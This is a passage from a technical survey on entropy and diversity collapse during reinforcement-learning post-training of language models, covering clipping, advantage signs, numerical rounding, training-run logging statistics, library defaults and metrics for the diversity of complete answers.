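Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance and the measured entropy differences "matched exactly". Two later studies did not reproduce this. Hao and colleagues compared the covariance estimate with the actual change in entropy at each step of GRPO training for three Qwen models. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.08, where 1 means the two quantities rank the steps identically and 0 means their rankings are uncorrelated. They argue that this is partly because the estimate assumes the same entropy for every prompt in a batch.

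Their own formula accounts for each token's clipping, advantage, probability and entropy. It achieved rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 and linear correlations of about 0.4. That is a clear improvement, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained, and they were comparing a rival's estimate with their own.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness, and they were not proposing a competing estimate. They recorded the covariance in five variants of GRPO training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it generally correlated only weakly with the change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW.

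The covariance may follow the general direction of a run without predicting individual steps, which are noisy. It does seem to identify the tokens that matter for entropy collapse. When Jin and colleagues removed the updates for a small random share of tokens with positive advantages, final entropy was 0.058 nats, compared with 0.018 in the standard run. When they removed the same share but chose tokens with a high covariance, a method called Clip-Cov, final entropy was 0.21 nats. The formula is therefore better supported as an explanation of collapse than as a way to predict entropy at each step.

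### The two sides of clipping

PPO's clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy has not yet changed and every probability ratio is 1. It begins to matter on later updates that use the same batch.

The usual clipping limit, $\varepsilon=0.2$, applies to the probability ratio, so it is much tighter for rare tokens in absolute terms. For a token with a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage, the clipped objective gives no further gain above 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach the limit at 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never limits its increase. If the rare token's probability rose by 20% in every batch, it would take 22 batches to reach 0.5.

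The upper clip applies to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens rarely reach it, so it mostly cancels updates that would have raised entropy by making rare tokens more likely. Upper clipping should therefore reduce entropy. The lower clip applies to tokens with negative advantages and should increase entropy, because it mostly cancels updates that would have made rare tokens even less likely. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events during the first ten steps of a GRPO run and confirmed that clipping mainly affected low-probability tokens.

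Park and colleagues isolated the two effects by training on random rewards. When rewards are unrelated to the answers, positive and negative advantages cancel on average, and the covariance term is zero. Any steady change in entropy must then come from clipping or from weaker effects, such as the sampling noise discussed in the previous section. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way, with three runs at each of several clipping settings. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits set to 0.2, the upper one had the stronger effect, so entropy fell.

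Random rewards also reduced entropy in Llama and Olmo models. When training started instead from a network with random weights, whose next-token distribution is close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the asymmetry depends on one token dominating at most positions. The clipping effects persisted when a KL penalty was added to the loss, which makes the result relevant to RLHF, where part of the reward model's score is noise. It suggests that even uninformative differences in score could reduce entropy, although the experiment did not involve training on human preferences.

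The theory behind these results uses simplified policies and optimisers, so Park and colleagues also tested a real AdamW update with true rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for one step, copied the model and the optimiser's internal state, and then took a second step with no clipping, with either clip alone, or with both. They measured entropy on the same partial answers each time. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006, which are small changes, but they come from a single step and a training run contains thousands.

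With true rewards over a full run, entropy fell even with the upper clip switched off, whereas with random rewards the same setting made it rise. The reward signal therefore lowers entropy separately from clipping. Jin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different clipping ranges, starting from an entropy of about 0.37 nats.

| Allowed range of the ratio | Final entropy (nats) |
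|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | 0.018 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.54 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

The model still lost more than 80% of its entropy without clipping, so clipping was not the main cause of the collapse. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 (Clip-Higher) preserved more entropy than removing both limits, because the lower limit still protected rare tokens.

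The upper clip can also affect what a policy can solve. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without it, and measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers to a problem is correct. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs, pass@32 was 58.5% without the upper clip and 53.5% with it, with a standard deviation of nearly 3 points in each case. The average accuracy of single answers was about 38% in both cases. Removing the lower clip instead of the upper one reduced both measures.

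Petrenko and colleagues prove that clipping keeps entropy within 20% of its previous value when $\varepsilon=0.2$. Their theorem assumes that every probability ratio stays inside the allowed range, which PPO encourages but does not guarantee. Even if the bound held, entropy could still collapse, because a 20% loss on each of ten batches would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

### Tokens with positive advantages

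When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of every alternative at that position. When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the sampled token's probability and distributes the difference among the alternatives. Because the policy mostly samples likely tokens, positive advantages tend to concentrate the distribution and negative ones tend to spread it out.

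Jin and colleagues tested this by discarding tokens according to the sign of their advantage. When they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.015 nats. When they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, it ended at 0.88 nats, more than twice its starting value. In a similar comparison, Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed rapidly with positive samples and stayed high with negative ones.

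Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. Hao and colleagues attribute it to the combination of rewarding likely tokens and penalizing rare ones. There is good evidence that positive advantages matter, since entropy did not collapse in the run without them. The run trained only on positive advantages is weaker evidence, because the standard run, which used all tokens, ended at 0.018 nats, and entropy could not fall much further.

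That high-entropy run averaged 42.7% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 45.0% for the standard run, although it did better with 64 attempts per problem. On two tests outside mathematics, its success rate with 64 attempts fell from 52.5% to 44.3%. Rewarding good answers is the part of training that lowers entropy, but it also teaches the policy to produce them more reliably.

The balance may differ in RLHF. In the GRPO experiments, every token in a correct answer had the same positive advantage, including the many that had no effect on whether the answer was correct. PPO with a value model estimates an advantage for each token, so a single answer can contain both positive and negative advantages. With an accurate value model, routine tokens would have advantages close to zero, and the update would leave their probabilities mostly unchanged. None of these experiments tested whether value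 models are accurate enough to slow the collapse.

### Reused batches, rounding and training software

Teams often take several update steps for each batch of answers, since generating answers is slow. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that wrote them, and the remaining updates are "off-policy". Jin and colleagues varied the number of steps per batch with the default clipping range:

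| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

With the upper limit at 1.28, entropy was already rising, and extra updates made it rise faster. Extra updates therefore amplify whatever trend exists. The researchers split each batch into smaller parts and used each part once, so four updates per batch also meant four times as many steps over the run. As a result, the comparison does not separate the effect of using outdated answers from the effect of taking more steps.

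Petrenko and colleagues found a similar contrast between algorithms when they trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. GRPO, with two passes over each batch, reduced entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO, which scores each answer against the average of the others and updates once per batch, reduced it considerably less. RLOO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but this does not explain the gap, because GRPO behaved almost identically without the division.

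Entropy also falls further when the training prompts are less varied. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on about 17,000 problems ended with an entropy of 0.118 nats, while models trained on 616 of those problems ended between 0.02 and 0.03. One of the small sets gave slightly better average accuracy than the full set, so a benchmark score may not reveal the loss of entropy.

Rounding can also lower entropy. Many teams train in bfloat16 (BF16), which saves memory by storing only about two to three significant digits. Common training software, including the default setup of Hugging Face Accelerate with FSDP2, converts the model's outputs to this format before later calculations. PPO then computes the probability ratio from the difference between two rounded log-probabilities. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the computed ratio too high on average. In their measurements,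 tokens hit the upper clip more often than they should and the lower clip less often, and both errors reduce entropy.

The average error is tiny for most tokens, so rounding may matter more for its effect on clipping. Near a probability of 0.01, neighbouring BF16 log-probabilities are 1/32 apart, so the computed ratio can be 1.169 or 1.206 but nothing in between. A true ratio of 1.19 is within the upper limit of 1.2, but more than half the time it is computed as 1.206 and PPO clips it. Near the lower limit of 0.8, the possible values are 0.804 and 0.779. A true ratio of 0.79 is therefore computed as 0.804 nearly half the time, and PPO does not clip it even though it is outside the limit. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the gaps are about 64 times smaller, so these errors mainly affect the rare tokens that keep entropy up.

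Calculating the ratio in full precision removes the problem. Petrenko and colleagues also switched the training to float16 (FP16), another 16-bit format, which has a smaller range but greater precision. This reduced a further mismatch between the probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and those computed by the software that trains on them. In a run of the DAPO algorithm on AppWorld, entropy had collapsed before the two changes and rose rapidly after them. The published comparison combines both changes, so it does not show which one mattered more.

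According to Petrenko and colleagues, some collapses that earlier papers reported may have been numerical artefacts. Two teams using the same algorithm and settings can see entropy move in opposite directions because their software rounds numbers differently. It is therefore risky to apply an entropy threshold from one codebase to another, and a software upgrade between training rounds can look like a change in the policy's behaviour.

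### How the decline feeds itself

An update can only reward answers that the policy has sampled. Suppose a good but unusual solution begins with a token whose probability is 0.01. In a group of 16 answers, that token appears at least once about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, any reward goes to answers that start differently, and raising the probability of their first tokens lowers the probability of this one. If it falls to 0.001, the token appears in fewer than 2% of groups, so updates have even fewer chances to reinforce the solution.

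In GRPO with rewards for correctness, the decline in entropy eventually stops by itself, because a prompt no longer pushes entropy down or up once all its answers get the same reward. The missing alternatives therefore do not return, even if all 16 answers are wrong.

A learned reward model changes this end point because its scores almost never tie. With such a model, GRPO magnifies even trivial differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the answers score 0.501 and half score 0.499, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. The policy can therefore keep sharpening after its answers have become nearly identical, in response to differences that may be only noise in the reward model.

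## Logging entropy and its companion statistics during a run

Policy entropy can fall fastest in the first few dozen steps, so logging has to start before the first update. The starting policy's values are the baseline, since absolute entropy depends on the model, the prompts and even how the software rounds numbers. Token entropy is the main statistic, and the others help explain why it changed or reveal losses of variety that it cannot measure.

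### Exact and sampled entropy

The exact entropy at a position uses the logits of the whole vocabulary. With logits $z_j$, sampling temperature $T$ and probabilities $p_j$, it is

$$H_t=\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}-\sum_j p_j\,\frac{z_j}{T}.$$

Training software already computes these logits to find the probability of each sampled token, so exact entropy takes little extra arithmetic, but it can take a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 32-bit copy of the logits for 16,384 positions takes up 9.8 GB. *训练配置参数与指标说明*, the July 2026 guide to the settings and metrics of the open-source training library verl, lists an option that computes entropy in chunks of 2,048 positions, which would shrink the copy to 1.2 GB.

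An estimate that takes less computation uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy sampled, and averages $-\log p$ over them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) writes the two expressions as equal, because entropy is by definition the average of $-\log p$ over tokens drawn from the policy. The twinkle-kit training library reports the estimate as "policy confidence", the exponential of the average log-probability, which rises as the estimated entropy falls.

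The estimate is very noisy at any one position. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats, but the estimate is 0.01 nats 99 times out of 100 and 4.6 nats otherwise. Over 100,000 such positions, the standard error is about 3% of the true value, so a full training batch gives a usable mean. The quantiles are not usable, because the value at each position mostly reflects which token was sampled.

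The tokens must also be sampled from the policy being measured, at the same temperature and without any cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. Suppose the policy that wrote the answers gave three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training has since changed them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The new policy's entropy is 0.11 nats, but averaging its $-\log p$ over the old tokens gives 1.40, because 30% of them are tokens it now almost never chooses. The estimate therefore rises while entropy collapses. One update changes probabilities far less than this, but the error grows as the batch ages.

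When an earlier policy wrote the answers, the exact formula is still correct at each position, but the average is taken over the positions in that policy's answers. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact formula in this case. Exact entropy is the better choice when there is enough memory to compute it.

### Why two teams' values may not match

Teams average token entropy in different ways. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages over the tokens in each answer and then over answers, which gives every answer equal weight. Averaging over all tokens at once gives longer answers more weight. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the same choice for the training loss, where the two options differ by one line of code.

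If a 100-token answer has an entropy of 0.5 nats per token and a 900-token answer has 0.1, the average over answers is 0.30 nats and the average over tokens is 0.14. If the long answer doubles in length and nothing else changes, the average over answers stays at 0.30, but the average over tokens falls to 0.12, which could be mistaken for the start of a collapse.

The average entropy should include only tokens that the policy wrote, not prompts, padding or text returned by tools. Suppose 30% of the tokens in a search agent's transcripts are its own, with an average entropy of 0.2 nats, and the rest come from retrieved pages, where its predictions would average 1.5 nats. Without a mask, the overall average is 1.11 nats. If the entropy on the agent's own tokens halves, that average falls only to 1.08.

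Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for part of the TRL training library, states that its length statistics exclude tool text but doesn't say whether entropy does too. Anyone training an agent would need to check the code to find out. TRL's entropy does exclude truncated answers if the user has chosen to leave them out of training.

Temperature changes the distribution, and therefore its entropy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) and Wang and colleagues both divide the logits by the temperature before computing entropy. For the distribution 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, entropy is then 0.80 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 1.2 and 0.48 at 0.6. With this method, lowering the sampling temperature partway through a run lowers the logged entropy even if the model hasn't changed.

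Measured entropy also depends on the prompts. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* measures it on each random batch of training prompts, so the value fluctuates with the mix of easy and hard ones. A fixed probe set removes this fluctuation. Hao and colleagues found in RLVR that entropy measured on training prompts carried over well to test prompts, which suggests that the training log is a fair guide to the trend. Any published entropy value should be accompanied by the averaging order, mask, temperature and prompts used.

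### Quantiles and totals

Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly entropy is distributed across tokens by having Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, answer AIME problems at a temperature of 1. In more than a million generated tokens, entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at 20% of them. The positions with the highest entropy often held words that can change the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest entropy completed words, code or formulas.

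Much of the gain from training also comes from these uncertain positions. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B base model with RLVR on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, it performed about as well as when trained on all tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than it did when trained on all tokens, while training on the other 80% clearly hurt performance. As in Hao and colleagues' runs, entropy changed mainly at positions where it was already high. The evidence comes from long mathematical reasoning, and the proportions could differ in chat answers.

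Mean entropy can fall by the same amount in different ways. Suppose 80% of positions have no entropy and 20% have 1 nat each, for a mean of 0.20. The mean falls to 0.10 if half of the uncertain positions become certain, and also if all of them drop to 0.5 nats. In the first case, the 95th percentile is still 1 nat, but the share of positions above 0.4 nats halves. In the second, the share is unchanged and the 95th percentile halves. Logging both an upper quantile and the share of positions above a fixed threshold is therefore useful, and the team can set the threshold using the starting policy. The median is of little use because it is close to zero from the start.

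A low mean token entropy can also hide variety in long answers, as in the earlier example of stories with eight plots. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer has about 4 nats of entropy, equivalent to about 55 equally likely answers, while a 20-token answer has only 0.4 nats, equivalent to 1.5. Logging the sum of token entropies for each answer, averaged over answers, shows this difference. The sum still counts different wordings of the same content as different answers, and only measures on complete answers can correct for that.

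For agents, averages can also combine contexts that behave differently. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports small experiments in which loss, reward, average entropy and average KL stayed stable while instability built up in the text that followed tool calls. It showed up in the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio between the trained and reference policies' token probabilities, which grew after tool calls but not in text-only contexts. The experiments concern instability rather than a loss of variety, but they show why statistics for agents should be split by context.

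### KL to the reference model

An exact calculation of the KL divergence would have to cover every possible answer, so software estimates it from samples. Write $u=\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for the log-ratio of a sampled token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Three estimators are common:

$$k_1=u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12u^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-u}-1+u.$$

The average of $k_1$ equals the true divergence, but individual values can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average only approximates the true divergence. $k_3$, which TRL uses, is never negative and has the correct average. The table applies all three to the sharpened distribution from earlier, with the original distribution as the reference.

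| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 | 4.49 | 16.0 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

In this example $k_3$ has the right average only because of rare, very large values, and its standard deviation is four times that of $k_1$. In 36% of 50-token samples, neither rare token appears, and the $k_3$ estimate is then 0.05 instead of 0.28. $k_3$ works well while the two models are close, but it is unreliable when the policy has almost stopped using tokens that are likely under the reference model, which is the case that matters for collapse.

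Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that $k_3$ does not always have lower variance than $k_1$, and that its variance can be unbounded. Their alternative uses the full vocabulary to compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, then sums these along each sampled answer. This estimate is correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. They tested it while training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared. They report no extra computation, but the method needs both models' full distributions, so it needs as much memory as exact entropy.

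According to PyTorch's documentation of one implementation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy in question. On other tokens it is still nonnegative, so it looks plausible on a chart, but it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

A KL estimator that is accurate for logging can still be a poor choice for the penalty, because its gradient may be biased and push the policy in a slightly wrong direction. *KDRL* (2025) notes that $k_3$ has an unbiased value but a biased gradient, while $k_2$ has a biased value but an unbiased gradient. In a small model of binary sequences, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that $k_1$ gave an unbiased gradient when added to the reward, while $k_3$ gave a strongly biased one in both the reward and the loss.

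von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, calls KL to the reference "perhaps the single most important diagnostic for RL training". That may be fair for detecting drift, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* similarly notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. For mode collapse, KL has a large blind spot. If the policy always gives one answer $y$, its divergence is $\log(1/\pi_0(y))$. When the reference model gave that answer 10% of the time, complete collapse costs only $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

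The same holds for kinds of answer. Suppose the reference model writes stories with ten equally common plots, and the policy always uses one of them but otherwise writes like the reference model. The KL divergence is again 2.3 nats, which is less than 0.005 nats per token over a 500-token story. A policy that chooses evenly among 100 unusual answers, each with a reference probability of 0.01%, has twice that divergence, 4.6 nats, even though it is far more varied than the collapsed policy.

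In PPO-based RLHF, logging the reward-model score separately from the KL penalty also helps, because their sum can stay flat while the score rises and the policy drifts from the reference model. TRL's PPO trainer reports both, according to von Csefalvay.

### Companion statistics

**Reward spread within a prompt** is the standard deviation of the rewards for several answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Unlike token entropy, it is measured on complete answers. If it falls, the answers have become more alike in whatever the reward measures. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2026) considers it the most important metric for GRPO, which learns from the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

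The spread of rewards over the whole batch can differ from the spread within each prompt's group of answers. Suppose eight answers to an easy problem all earn 1 and eight answers to a hard one all earn 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 over the batch, the largest possible, but 0 within each group. TRL and Swift, another training library, both log a metric called `reward_std`. Swift computes it within each group and then averages across groups. TRL's current documentation defines it over the full batch, so von Csefalvay's advice to read TRL's value as the within-group spread no longer matches the documentation.

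With a learned reward model, the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt depends partly on the model's scoring scale, which can change whenever a team retrains the reward model. A small spread doesn't prove that the answers are alike, since different answers can be equally good. A run that samples one answer per prompt, as verl does by default, has no spread to measure unless the team draws extra answers for some prompts.

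**The share of prompts with no spread** is the fraction of prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. It reacts later than the average spread. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for GRPO on image-generating diffusion models, describes a decline in the average spread as an early warning that typically appears before this share jumps. The arithmetic supports this for rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of 16 answers. When the success rate on a prompt rises from 50% to 80%, the standard deviation of its rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but only 3% of groups have identical rewards at 80%. At a 95% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.22 and 44% of groups have identical rewards.

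The share does not distinguish prompts that the policy always solves from those it never solves, so each needs its own count. Reward-model scores almost never tie exactly, so in RLHF the share stays near zero even when the answers are nearly identical. Treating scores within a small tolerance as tied makes it usable.

**Clip fraction** is the share of tokens whose probability ratio has crossed PPO's limits. The upper and lower limits need separate counts because they have opposite effects on entropy.

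How to interpret the clip fraction depends on how many updates the trainer makes per batch. TRL's GRPO trainer makes one by default, so there is nothing to clip. Von Csefalvay's interpretation of a clip fraction below 1%, as a sign of a very cautious learning rate or some other fault, does not apply under this default. verl's default batch sizes give four updates per batch, so its clip fraction is informative.

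**Answer length and truncation rate** are needed to interpret entropy, since a change in length alone can change average entropy. According to von Csefalvay, if the answers to a prompt converge on similar lengths, their content often converges soon afterwards. Truncation can also make lengths similar, because every answer that reaches the limit has the same length. Logging the average length of only the answers that ended naturally avoids this problem. Their average reward is also worth logging, since a reward model or checker may score unfinished answers differently.

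**Repetition** can be measured simply as the share of four-token sequences that have already occurred in the same answer. This distinguishes looping from collapse. A policy stuck in a loop is nearly certain of each next token, so a few long looping answers can lower the average entropy per token even if the policy's choices elsewhere have not narrowed. The measure does not detect a policy that gives the same fluent answer every time.

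**The probability of the top token**, averaged over positions, measures how much the policy concentrates on its most likely token. The share of positions where it exceeds 0.9, which Park and colleagues tracked, is easier to interpret. Entropy also depends on the many tokens that the policy rarely uses. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and one alternative has the rest, entropy is 0.69 nats; if 1,000 alternatives share the rest equally, it is 4.1 nats. A rise in entropy with no change in the top token's probability may therefore mean that the policy is spreading probability over unsuitable tokens rather than regaining useful choices.

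### What the libraries report by default

The documentation for TRL's GRPO trainer and for verl shows that a team using default settings would miss several of these statistics.

| Statistic | TRL (GRPO) | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Logged | Off |
| KL to the reference | Only if β is nonzero; the default is 0 | Only with a KL term in the loss or reward; both are off |
| Reward spread | Full-batch standard deviation, plus the share with no spread | Mean, maximum and minimum reward only |
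| Clip fraction | Separate lower and upper values | Overall value |
| Length and truncation | Logged, with a separate length for answers that ended naturally | Logged |
| Entropy quantiles, repetition, top-token probability | Not listed | Not listed |

The default validation in verl generates a single answer per prompt and always picks the most likely token, so it cannot show a loss of variety.

Metric names also differ between libraries. verl's `ppo_kl` and the `approx_kl` in RLinf's *Training Metrics* compare the policy with a recent version of itself, not with the reference model, so they can stay small even as the policy gradually drifts far from the reference. RLinf logs policy entropy as `entropy_loss`. In TRL, `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of truncated answers, while RLinf's `clipped_ratio` is the average of the clipped probability ratios.

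### The statistics side by side

These statistics complement one another, and most take little enough compute to log at every step. The exception is KL in a run without a KL penalty, because computing it requires an extra pass through the reference model. A team can compute it every few steps on part of a batch.

| Statistic | Computation | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Average exact entropy over the policy's own tokens | Low arithmetic, high memory unless chunked | Broad loss of uncertainty | Where the loss occurred; sameness of content |
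| Entropy quantiles | 80th and 95th percentiles; share above a fixed value | Negligible once exact entropy is available | Loss of choice at decision points | Whether the choices affect content |
| Entropy per answer | Sum over tokens, averaged over answers | Negligible | Short answers with few alternatives | Rewordings of the same answer |
| KL to the reference | $k_1$, $k_3$ or exact divergence at each position | A pass through the reference model | Drift and broken models | Collapse onto answers the reference model already favoured |
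| Reward spread within prompts | Standard deviation per prompt, then average | Several answers per prompt | Answers converging in reward | Different answers with equal rewards |
| Share of prompts with no spread | Count of prompts with equal rewards, or nearly equal ones | Several answers per prompt | Prompts that no longer teach GRPO anything | Early narrowing; with exact ties, most collapse in RLHF |
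| Clip fraction, lower and upper | Share of tokens beyond each limit | Negligible | Clipping that holds back rare tokens | Everything, if each batch gets one update |
| Length and truncation | Mean and spread of length; share of answers at the limit | Negligible | Length drift that distorts other averages | Similar content at varied lengths |
| Repetition | Share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer | Low | Loops | The same fluent answer to every request |
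| Top-token probability | Mean, and share of positions above 0.9 | Negligible with full logits | Near-certain choices, even when unlikely tokens inflate entropy | Differences among the alternatives |

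## Measuring the diversity of complete answers

Token entropy does not separate differences in reasoning from differences in wording, as *DyJR* (2026), a paper on RLVR, points out. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that semantic diversity responded almost three times as strongly to token entropy after fine-tuning. The same fall in entropy can therefore mean a large loss of variety in one model and a small loss in another. To measure the loss, a team has to sample complete answers and compare them.

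### Building a probe set

A probe set is a fixed set of prompts that a team uses to sample answers with the same settings at every checkpoint. It should mix three kinds of prompt, because a loss of variety means something different for each.

Open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories or views on contested questions, test variety that users want for its own sake. An early study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), used 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models to test whether the models could still write as different authors. Successive versions of GPT-3 became worse at this. More recent tests are broader. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, on 15 tasks that included fiction, contested topics, summaries, code and mathematics.

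Prompts with several correct answers show whether the policy is losing usable alternatives. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built 108 such prompts from programming competition problems. They kept each problem's description of the input but removed the description of what the program should compute, so any program that runs is acceptable. Two programs count as different if they give different outputs on the same test inputs, which a computer can check exactly.

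Prompts with one correct answer serve as a control. For these, less variety is good if accuracy rises, but otherwise the policy may be converging on wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that the most frequent of 16 sampled answers was correct less often than the answer produced by always picking the most likely token.

The prompts should not appear in the training data. Six of the 15 test sets in the Olmo study shared 7–30% of their material with the post-training data, although the results on these sets followed the same pattern as those on the other nine.

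Published studies draw between 10 and 32 answers per prompt, for roughly 100 to 800 prompts per task. A probe set with 100 prompts of each kind, 16 answers per prompt and 500 tokens per answer needs 2.4 million tokens per checkpoint. A sample of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including a type of answer that the policy produces 10% of the time, but only a 15% chance of including one that it produces 1% of the time. A probe of this size therefore detects the loss of common alternatives much better than the loss of rare ones.

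The length limit should be high enough that few answers reach it. Karouzos and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens because some of their models reason at length before answering. They removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so their scores cover only the final answers. The system prompt, the chat template and the exact versions of any scoring models also need to stay the same, since a change in scores caused by an updated scoring model can be mistaken for a change in the policy.

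### Within prompts and across prompts

Let $D$ be any metric that takes a set of answers and returns a number, and let $y_{i,j}$ be answer $j$ of $K$ to prompt $i$ of $N$. Kirk and colleagues define the two forms of diversity as

$$D_{\text{per-input}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}),\qquad D_{\text{across-input}}=D(\{y_{1,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\}).$$

With their settings, the per-input score is an average over sets of 16 answers, while the across-input score uses one set of 500. Many metrics change with the size of the set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. To compare them, a team can compute the across-input score on many random sets of 16 answers, each from a different prompt. The across-input score also depends on how varied the prompts are, so adding a batch of similar prompts lowers it even if the policy has not changed.

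### Metrics of wording

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different sequences of $n$ tokens in a set of answers. It divides this count by the number one would expect from random draws from the vocabulary:

$$\text{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\Big[1-\big(\frac{V-1}{V}\big)^T\Big]}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ is their total number and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Studies usually average the score over $n=1$ to 5. The denominator is meant to stop long answers from scoring badly just because they have more chances to repeat n-grams.

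EAD can still fall simply because answers have become longer. Its correction is based on random draws from the vocabulary, which rarely repeat a token when the vocabulary is large, whereas ordinary text often repeats common words. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and sixteen answers of 100 tokens each, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 1,590 out of 1,600, so the correction changes the score by less than 1%.

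More seriously, EAD measures only wording. On story prompts, the EAD of one line of Olmo models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while a measure of semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied phrases but were more alike in content.

Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. It treats each answer as a translation and the other answers as reference versions:

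$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i;\{y_j\}_{j\ne i}\big).$$

Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the sampled answers, with each answer scored against the others as references. BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of an answer's one- to four-token sequences that also occur in the references, with a penalty for short answers. Unlike the other metrics here, a higher Self-BLEU means less variety. Self-BLEU treats paraphrases as different answers, and it tends to rise with the number of samples because each answer has more references to match.

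### Metrics of meaning

Embedding distance, often labelled SBERT after a family of sentence encoders, uses a model that turns each answer into a vector $e_i$. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs:

$$D_{\text{SBERT}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

The score is 0 if all the vectors point in the same direction and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Two answers that argue opposite sides of a question can still have similar vectors because they share a topic. Encoders also read only a limited number of tokens, so the score may ignore the later parts of long answers.

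Entailment-based diversity targets disagreement more directly. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the first probability minus the second, averaged over both orders of the pair, and

$$D_{\text{NLI}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}.$$

A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means that they are unrelated, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

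These classifiers were trained on single sentences, so longer answers need to be split up. Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, comparing the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated. Contradictions are also hard to interpret. On contested topics, one Olmo model still contradicted itself across samples after its phrasing had converged, and the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

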